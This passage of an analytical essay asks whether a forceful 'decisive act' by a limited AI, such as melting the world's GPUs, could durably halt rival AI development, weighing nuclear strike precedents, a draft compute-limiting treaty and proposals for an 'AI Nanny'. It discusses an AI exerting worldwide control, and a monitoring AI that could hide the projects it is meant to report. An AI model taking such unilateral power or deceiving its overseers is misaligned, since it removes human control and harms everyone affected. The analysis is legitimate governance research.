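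If the act destroyed the factories as well, the delay would last years. An advanced chip plant takes years to build and bring up to full output even when all its suppliers are in business. Only one or a few companies can make some of the machines it needs, and those companies depend on specialised suppliers of their own. Nobody has had to restore the whole chain at once, so there is no record of how long that takes. It would take much longer if the machine makers did not survive.

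A shortage of chips would also slow research on methods, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which included some small experiments. The team found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply work them out on small models and scale them up.

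Epoch AI's essay describes experiments that suggest why. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In a run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result, and in a run thirty times larger it needed about a twenty-sixth. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, the scale of a large modern run in that study, gives a total compute saving of more than 20,000x for the modern design. Most of the saving comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The extrapolation goes five powers of ten beyond the experiments, so the figure is shaky. If the pattern is right, some of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from using a few old ones on ever larger runs, and that source of progress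 would end without chips.

Research would not stop altogether. The published methods and datasets would remain, and people could keep cleaning and extending the datasets with ordinary computers. Epoch AI's essay attributes a large share of recent progress to better data, partly because AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. A shortage of chips might also push researchers towards methods that use fewer of them.

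Skill could fade too. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons relies on tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that experienced people pass on by working with others and cannot fully write down. They concluded that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft. Training large models also takes such judgement, but AI developers can store far more of their work as code, datasets and weights, which others can use on new chips without the original developers. Chip manufacturing is a closer parallel, because a factory's output depends on the experience of its staff, and a long closure would scatter them.

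This loss takes a long time. After a five-year gap, most of the engineers would still be working, and many would have spent the gap on smaller systems. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on a whole generation going without practice, which happens only if somebody stops people from practicing or everyone loses interest. If the owner of the limited AI does nothing after the act, nobody will be stopping them, and it is unlikely that everyone would lose interest while the technology is so valuable.

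### The same figures in a world without chips

None of the growth rates would stay the same. The 1.4x a year for hardware comes from a working industry with enormous sales. After the act, the price of compute would jump. The industry would at first be recovering old designs, so prices might later fall much faster than 1.4x a year until they returned to their old level. The 3x for methods comes from years when developers kept training larger models, and it would probably drop by an unknown amount. The 16x to 60x for catch-up would lose most of its basis, because it depends on many developers training many models and learning from better ones.

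The lags of four to seven months would still indicate roughly how advanced the downloaded models on private disks were on the day of the act, at least for the abilities tested, but they would no longer predict when anyone returns. Those copies would be of limited use at first, because an act that melted every GPU would also melt the graphics cards in home computers, and the remaining processors would run large models very slowly.

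Suppose that new chips arrive after five years and that compute then costs ten times as much as before the act. These numbers are invented, as is the original price of $1 billion. If methods didn't improve during the gap, a training run at the danger threshold would cost $10 billion. If they improved 1.5x a year on the remaining computers, it would cost about $1.3 billion, and if they somehow kept improving 3x a year, about $41 million. In all three cases, a government willing to pay $10 billion could return as soon as the new chips arrived. The research done during the gap would determine how many poorer actors could return at the same time.

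## What have past attempts to stop a technology by one blow achieved?

Nobody has tried to stop AI development by force, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Some think the United States missed a chance after 1945, when it alone had the bomb and could have kept other countries from building one. Others point out that the Soviet Union, though poorer and damaged by war, needed only four years to build its own.

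### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and its officials disagreed widely about how long its monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime science, had warned that any nation with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, talked of up to twenty years. He thought the Soviet Union had backward industry and lacked good uranium ore, and he worked to buy up the supply elsewhere. In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of a Soviet bomb.

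The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet engineers copied an American design supplied by spies, but the Soviet Union still had to find and mine uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, correctly expected materials to set the pace but overestimated how scarce they were.

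He also wanted to use the lead. In January 1946 he wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country it wasn't firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some members of the American elite were still calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s, after the United States had lost its monopoly.

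The United States never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb. It had only nine bombs of its own in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. An attack would probably have meant war with the largest army in Europe, and after winning, the United States would have had to stay in the country to make sure nobody restarted the program.

The United States instead tried to control atomic weapons by agreement. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet leaders feared that this order of steps would preserve the American monopoly,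 and in December they refused to endorse the plan.

Nobody struck, so the episode cannot show whether a strike would have worked, but it does show how badly those with a lead can misjudge how long it will last. If the owner of a limited AI made the same mistake as Groves and planned for twenty years of safety, rivals would return after four.

### Osirak

Nuclear bombs are made mainly from plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or from enriched uranium, in which machines such as centrifuges have raised the share of atoms that split easily. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started running. According to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed to have set Iraq back at least a decade. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later spoke of as many as 15 years.

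The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the raid on Osirak had little to delay. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year were about 1 kg (the CIA), 2 kg (the Iraqis), 4 kg (the French) and 8 kg (the Israelis). Even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kg, so making enough for one bomb would have taken between eight months and five years. It would also have required some 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in front of French technicians, who were always on site. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

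The raid also changed Iraq's aims. Three months later Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, to work on a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

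In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme. She found that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a new, covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. In an article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome* (2011), she adds that before June 1981 Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to getting the bomb.

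She goes further than Reiter in claiming that the programme didn't exist. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, though his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, whom other insiders accuse of exaggeration. Nobody had organised or funded the work Saddam ordered, so it can reasonably be counted as a programme or not. An American intelligence assessment from August 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), had already suggested both a temporary setback and possibly a greater interest in the bomb.

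The best case for the raid is based on the fact that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best-argued, holds that Iraq's switch from plutonium to uranium caused problems it could not solve. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for a war to stop it for good. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even with the reactor, because it had not worked out the rest of the weapon. He cites an estimate that, without the war, Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

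That would have been in 1995, fourteen years after the raid, but the delay should be counted from the date when Iraq would have had the material if Osirak had survived, and nobody knows that date. Even if Reiter underestimates the delay, the lasting result, on Pollack's argument, came from a war that began for unrelated reasons.

### Syria and Iran

Israel's second raid looks like a clearer success. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep international inspectors from learning more. No evidence has emerged that it tried again. The delay has lasted nineteen years so far, but for much of that time Syria was in a civil war, which began in 2011 and would have disrupted any programme.

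Iran had a much larger nuclear programme, and its enemies have attacked it repeatedly. Around 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Estimates of the delay ranged from almost nothing to two years. Iran replaced the machines within months and later installed thousands more. In April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power, and within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer than before to the 90% preferred for weapons.

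In between, a 2015 agreement did what sabotage had not, getting Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium, store about two thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. Fields notes that inspectors were still certifying Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. A leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. A second, longer campaign began in late February 2026. By August the main sites were badly damaged, but Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought Iran might still hold enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs after further processing.

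It is hard to tell whether the strikes have worked, because they also ended most inspections. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that his staff had seen no repair or reconstruction of the bombed sites since June 2025. But he said they had been unable to verify the status of Iran's nuclear material, including the 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that it had declared. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors meant to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. In March 2026, Mediafax adds, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly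 enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

In June 2026 Grossi insisted that inspections would take place (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). In November Iran refused to allow them while the United States was threatening to attack it (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*). That month the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (*The threat from Isfahan*, 2026) that the strikes had delayed Iran significantly, but warned that the Isfahan plant remained a major threat and that Iran still had the resources to rebuild.

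### Iraq after 1991

The longest well-documented halt was to Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War, and bombing caused only a small part of it. American aircraft hit many Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991, but Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed, and that some plants escaped because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. The ceasefire terms then forced Iraq to admit inspectors with wide powers, who found the secret programme and dismantled it. Sanctions restricted what Iraq could import.

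American investigators established after the 2003 invasion that Iraq never restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. Saddam led the country throughout, so the attacks of 1981 and 1991 make an unusually close comparison. Israel did not follow up its 1981 attack, and the programme's staff grew more than seventeenfold. The programme ended after the 1991 war, when the victors continued to monitor Iraq. But Iraq had just lost that war to a large coalition, which gave the inspectors a power that Israel never had.

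Even so, maintaining this control took more force. In 1993 the US Navy fired missiles at an enrichment plant that had largely survived the war, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In 1998 American and British aircraft bombed the country again, and inspectors were then absent until late 2002. The United States, the chief enforcer, invaded partly because its leaders believed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. They could not tell that the control had held for twelve years.

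### What made some effects last

In a 2011 study, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target country's ability to build a bomb. The peacetime raids caused only modest delays. The wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. In 1943, the Allies dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, but this set production back by only a few months.

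Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, write that it helped the attackers in Iraq and Syria that each target had concentrated its programme at one site and depended on foreign suppliers. A raid could scare these suppliers off, as when France refused to rebuild Osirak. Iran had neither weakness, since it had spread out its plants and trained enough people to rebuild them. They also found that strikes delayed a programme most when the attacker moved long before the threat was near, which is also when other countries are least likely to accept the attack as legitimate.

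In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests, as a plausible hypothesis, that the timing of an attack matters because of what the target has already invested. A state with only a small programme may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its leaders have both more to lose by stopping and a new reason to want a deterrent. States in between might rebuild or give up. She doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting answer without an offer that makes the target feel safer.

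A strike might also discourage countries that were never hit. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argues that after the bombing of Iran every leader must expect a secret weapons programme to end in a confrontation with the Pentagon, a view that The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes. This effect would be hard to see because it would consist of programmes that never began. But Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from the strike on Osirak to scatter and hide their facilities.

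There are too few cases to tell how often a single blow works. Many of the 16 attacks hit the same few sites, and only two, Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime. Suppose one of these two was a lasting success and the other a failure, and that each such raid has the same independent chance q of lasting success. The probability of exactly one success in two raids is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% if q is a half, but still 18% if q is one in ten or nine in ten, so two cases rule out very little.

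Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states strike when they expect the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Such targets may also be unusually determined to rebuild, which would make strikes look less effective than they would be against others. Still, the cases show that a technically successful raid can leave a rival more determined, and that destroying a country's plants doesn't by itself keep it from rebuilding them.

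### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor, because it is a huge building that uses a lot of power. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking, while a simple bomb needs about as much plutonium today as in 1945. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the same run will take about 400 of those chips after five years. They would fit in an ordinary building, so inspectors would find them harder to detect.

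The supply of chips is a better target than uranium was. Soviet geologists found ore once they had a reason to search for it, but chip factories have to be built. After the raid, Iraq could still buy centrifuge technology from West Germany, because nobody had attacked its suppliers. Destroying the world's few chip factories would delay everyone, including any potential suppliers.

Commercial demand would help rivals recover from a blow against AI. After 1981 France gave up one reactor contract, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the work. Advanced chips have customers in almost every industry, who would press for new factories even if they had no interest in dangerous AI. AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet engineers had the American bomb design but still needed years to make the plutonium, whereas anyone with a stolen copy of a finished AI and enough surviving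 chips could run it almost at once.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, failure would also do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, the United States could still deter them from using it. A misaligned AI might not respond to threats, and its makers might not know that they had built one. Stopping most countries most of the time has been tolerable with nuclear weapons, but it might not be with AI.

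The strongest argument for a decisive act is that the attacker Yudkowsky imagines, with machines that can reach every chip on Earth, would have a lead no state has had. Such an attacker would avoid many of the failures in the nuclear record. It would not miss plants through ignorance, as the Americans did in 1991, or need to fear an army like the one that protected the Soviet Union in 1946. But Israel hit exactly what it aimed at in 1981, and the programme that followed was larger because nobody stayed to prevent it. An attacker with a far greater lead could stay more easily, if it kept that lead and was willing to go on using it.

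## What would have to be controlled afterwards, and would the burden grow?

Otto Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, argues that anyone who stops the rivals has to go on stopping them for good. Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, sees a decisive act as close to a form of regulation. His argument has five steps:

1. People are safe only if nobody ever builds a powerful misaligned AI. One safe AI is not enough, because sooner or later somebody else will build an unsafe one.
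2. Melting the world's GPUs prevents this only while the melting continues. The AI would also have to melt every later chip, and any other future hardware that could run a dangerous AI.
3. A decisive act by a state is then an extreme, and illegal, way of regulating AI. Barten counts as regulation anything that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any length of time.
4. Without such an act, even a developer who had solved alignment would need regulation, because many others would run powerful AI without safeguards.
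5. A system that can keep advanced AI from almost everyone can also keep it from the leading laboratories. If it lasts, it removes the danger even if nobody ever solves alignment.

Barten concludes that people who mainly want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and could leave alignment to industry. He is tentative about the endless melting and writes only that one may argue for it. He also mentions a later version of Yudkowsky's example, in which the AI subtly alters all GPUs so that nobody can use them to create an AGI. Someone would have to alter every new chip too.

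The last step is the most doubtful. Rules that bind almost everyone may need little technical change to bind everyone, but the leading laboratories benefit from rules that hold back only their competitors and would probably resist rules that stopped them too. Barten also accepts that nobody would have to prevent unsafe AIs if aligned ones could reliably protect people from them, but he bets that they couldn't.

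### What enforcement would have to cover

The most detailed description of what would have to be controlled comes from MIRI's technical governance team. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that governments build and eventually use an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They want the halt to last as long as people need, whether years, decades or centuries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt, led by the United States and China. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

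Unlike a decisive act, the treaty relies on consent, but an owner who had stopped the rivals by force would have to watch much the same things, and watch them worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

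The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Nobody may carry out a run above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 took an estimated 21 times as much.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They see the code and the data, and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

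By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of them are on private computers, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them, but it forbids training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to a site it has declared to inspectors. It would update its list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private owners would be affected. A cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform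 10²⁴.

New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes one essential type of machine, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could jointly cap the number produced each year.

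Inspectors at the data centres would need to tell whether the chips are training a new AI or running an existing one. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slower cables would hinder training more. If inspectors still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

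The draft assumes that nobody has yet built an AI that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Scher and colleagues write that if such an AI existed, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. A decisive act requires a very powerful AI, so its owner would probably have to control the running of models from the first day, starting with its own. If someone stole a copy, limits on training would no longer be enough. Barnett and Scher judge that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to keep out the most capable states.

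The owner might have an easier job than the treaty's inspectors in one respect. Finding the chips people already have is among the hardest parts of the plan, and melting them all would make that unnecessary. It would also lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a dangerous AI after deciding to break the rules. The treaty's drafters estimate that if governments scrapped all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose to leave the chips in use because AI has many safe uses and they think inspectors can keep track of the hardware.

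### Why the limits have to tighten

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Governments would lower the limit over the years as training became more efficient. Under a fixed limit, each improvement in methods would let people build a more capable AI without breaking the rule.

The limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall for the same reason. A cluster of n chips, each performing r operations a second, takes C/(n × r) seconds to perform C operations. If better methods cut the operations a run needs to a third each year, a run that takes 16 chips two years today would take them eight months a year from now, and less than a month three years from now. To keep the same margin of safety, inspectors would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to one in about two and a half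 years.

The effect on the number of sites depends on how many there are of each size. Suppose, for illustration, that at the start only a cluster of 100,000 chips could train a dangerous AI, that ten sites in the world have one, and that there are ten times as many sites for every tenfold fall in cluster size. The judgements in the table's last column come from Scher and colleagues, and everything else in it follows from these invented numbers.

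| Smallest dangerous cluster | Sites with at least that many chips | Time until then if methods improve 3x a year | Time until then if methods improve 1.2x a year | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 10 | None | None | Easy |
| 10,000 chips | 100 | 2.1 years | 12.6 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 4.2 years | 25 years | Unclear |
| 100 chips | 10,000 | 6.3 years | 38 years | May be quite hard below this size |
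| 16 chips | 62,500 | 8 years | 48 years | Probably challenging |
| 1 chip | 1,000,000 | 10.5 years | 63 years | Draft allows these outside declared sites |

The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. In the example, with methods improving 3x a year, AI inspectors would have to monitor more sites than that in under four years.

Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every site forever. They could make owners move small clusters into a few large buildings and use their chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Controls built into the chips might later allow remote inspection, and robust ones would take two to five years to develop, according to a 2024 estimate that the drafters cite. Both measures would reduce the work at known sites but wouldn't reveal undeclared clusters, so most of the growing burden would be in searching for those.

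This growth raises the yearly risk that enforcement fails. Suppose each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of hiding a project that builds a dangerous AI. With ten sites the total risk is about 0.1% a year, with 1,000 it is nearly 10%, and with 10,000 it is 63%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the enforcer would have to cut each site's chance by two-thirds every year. Even then, enforcement would eventually fail, because the risk would recur every year.

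Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at 3x a year. After an invention like that, a compute ceiling that had been low enough would be too high, possibly without anyone noticing. A kind of AI that needed far less compute would make the ceiling useless. If progress continued at the usual rate, the drafters expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

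### Stopping the research as well

The draft therefore forbids or restricts research that would make general AI much more capable for a given amount of compute, or much cheaper to train. It also covers training methods designed to work outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. It bars countries from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. Yudkowsky was stricter in *TIME*. He considered an exception only for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and would have dropped it immediately if it complicated matters.

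In the example, slowing research from 3x to 1.2x a year means 1,000 chips become dangerous in 25 years instead of about four. If research stopped, the number of sites to watch would stay at ten unless more people bought large clusters. Few other measures would do as much to limit the burden of watching chips, but slowing or stopping research would also require watching people.

The number of people who would have to be monitored depends on whom the enforcer worries about. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The relevant chip companies employ roughly a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where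 they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers who reported secret projects would receive protection and asylum.

Research may be harder to monitor than computing hardware, even though it would mean watching 5,000 researchers rather than searching a million sites. A large data centre uses a lot of power and somebody has to buy its chips, whereas a new idea may leave no trace until somebody uses it. The drafters think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project. They are less confident about small groups exploring other kinds of AI, which might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

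Restricting research might get easier with time, unlike the search for chips. The drafters expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop many of them without surveillance. Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Some unwritten skills would also be lost as the people who built today's models retired.

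AI systems that can do research would add to the burden of control. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems were not obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much. They also warned that checking what people use an AI for is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one, and gets harder as AI improves. An AI able to stop every rival could presumably help with AI research too, so its owner would have to control what every user asked it to do.

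### A human agency

Under the draft treaty, a technical agency would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, and a council consisting at first of the United States and China would supervise it. A country that suspected another of hiding a project could request an inspection. Once the council agreed, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

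The council has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of them gather its own intelligence on the other. The agency would thus have the most power over third countries, while the two countries with the best chance of building a dangerous AI would be monitored largely through each other's spying.

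If inspections and sanctions failed, members could resort to what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended, and they could not permanently occupy territory. This resembles the treatment of Iraq after 1991 more than the raid on Osirak, since there would be inspections both before and after the use of force.

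An agency run by people also works at human speed. Under the draft's separate dispute procedure, a country accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The drafters hope these deadlines are short enough that countries will wait for a ruling before using force.

### An AI that polices the others

An AI could do the watching itself. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI that would keep things on Earth under control while people worked out how to create a good Singularity (runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level). *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes a mildly superhuman AI that would have surveillance powers and would delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or prevent it forever.

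According to the Alignment Forum's entry, a Nanny AI would be connected to a worldwide surveillance network and control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* adds that it would prevent any technological development that could hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people prompted it to, and hand over control to another AI at a preset time.

Goertzel's idea has an advantage over an agency of people. An AI could check a million sites without pause and far more cheaply than human inspectors could, so it might keep up as the ceiling fell, while a human agency would soon fall behind.

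Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts for humanity's good. Goertzel admits that the Nanny carries risks but thinks it may be a necessary evil.

Their objection also bears on the case for a decisive act, which depends on giving the AI one bounded task, and guarding the world for decades is hardly bounded. A Nanny that has to prevent any technology that could hinder it must also stay ahead of everyone trying to invent one. Its owner would have to keep it competitive, which a decisive act was supposed to make unnecessary. The planned handover limits how long the Nanny rules, but if people haven't solved alignment by then, they must either extend its rule or give control to an AI they don't trust.

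A weaker system could be used only for monitoring. It might compare satellite images, chip sales and electricity use, and leave people to decide what to do about anything suspicious. It would not need to control robots or choose targets. But people would depend on its reports, and if it were misaligned, it could hide the project they were looking for.

### States that sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher discuss a similar one called "Threat of Sabotage". Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that alarms it, so all of them develop AI slowly. If the threat is believable, states may never have to carry it out. The arrangement requires little cooperation between states and no central enforcer, such as an international agency or a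 single owner of a superior AI.

Sabotage works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and damage it before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of special chips, but they warn that this could change. As the compute needed falls, a project becomes quicker to set up and harder to see, so rivals have less warning and less time to decide and strike. This weakens sabotage as well as inspections. A ban on research would also be harder to arrange among states that rely on the threat of attack rather than on trust.

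Another difficulty, raised by Barnett and Scher, is that AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing their work, yet open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. Few projects would choose this level of protection, and one that had been attacked would want more protection, as Iraq did after Osirak.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and they stress that thinking about the arrangement is at an early stage. It would be a strange choice for the owner of a limited AI, because it needs several states strong enough to hurt each other. It makes more sense as a fallback if the act only delays the rivals and no one can hold them back alone.

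### Who pays, and what failure looks like

The members of the treaty's council, at first the United States and China, would pay for the agency. These two countries also have the largest AI industries to restrain. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and both countries would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Chip owners could keep their chips but might have to move them, and the drafters suggest that the American government could compensate those whose chips it took. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips or chip-making machines from its members. Everyone would forgo any benefits of more capable AI.

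After a decisive act, the AI's owner would have to pay for enforcement unless it could make others pay. The act's victims would have less reason to cooperate than countries that had signed a treaty, so the owner would probably need more inspectors and more force. It could also use its AI for much of the work, but that would carry the risks of an AI Nanny.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite it. Scher and colleagues hold that one country building one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the treaty they propose would have to prevent even a single failure of this kind.

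A country might also leave openly. The draft requires a year's notice and the removal or destruction of all the country's large chip clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build bombs despite sanctions.

Enforcement could also break down before anyone had built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the treaty and secret projects by governments inside it as the two main threats. They accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves. Suspicion could push leaders to abandon the treaty even if no hidden project existed. An owner who had stopped all rivals by force would face the same choice whenever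 its inspectors lost track of some chips, and if it decided to build first, it would be cutting corners on safety again.

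## Could such control last, and at what price?

Whoever can inspect every large cluster of chips, cap the output of chip factories and forbid a line of research has great power over everyone else. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett on MIRI's team) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that halting AI for more than a few decades would probably take a worldwide police state. He meant a halt that governments impose by law. An owner who stopped everyone by force would face the same pressures with fewer willing partners.

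### Why Barnett expects a police state

Barnett argues that a country could gain a lot by building advanced AI while others held back. Governments would collect more tax if none undercut the others' rates on capital, yet tax havens survive because each profits from the money that flows in. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work cheaply would be worth far more to a country than a low tax rate. He thinks the first country to build one might become richer than the rest of the world combined within ten years. Only an authority above national governments could keep every country from trying, and creating one might mean war with those that refused to join.

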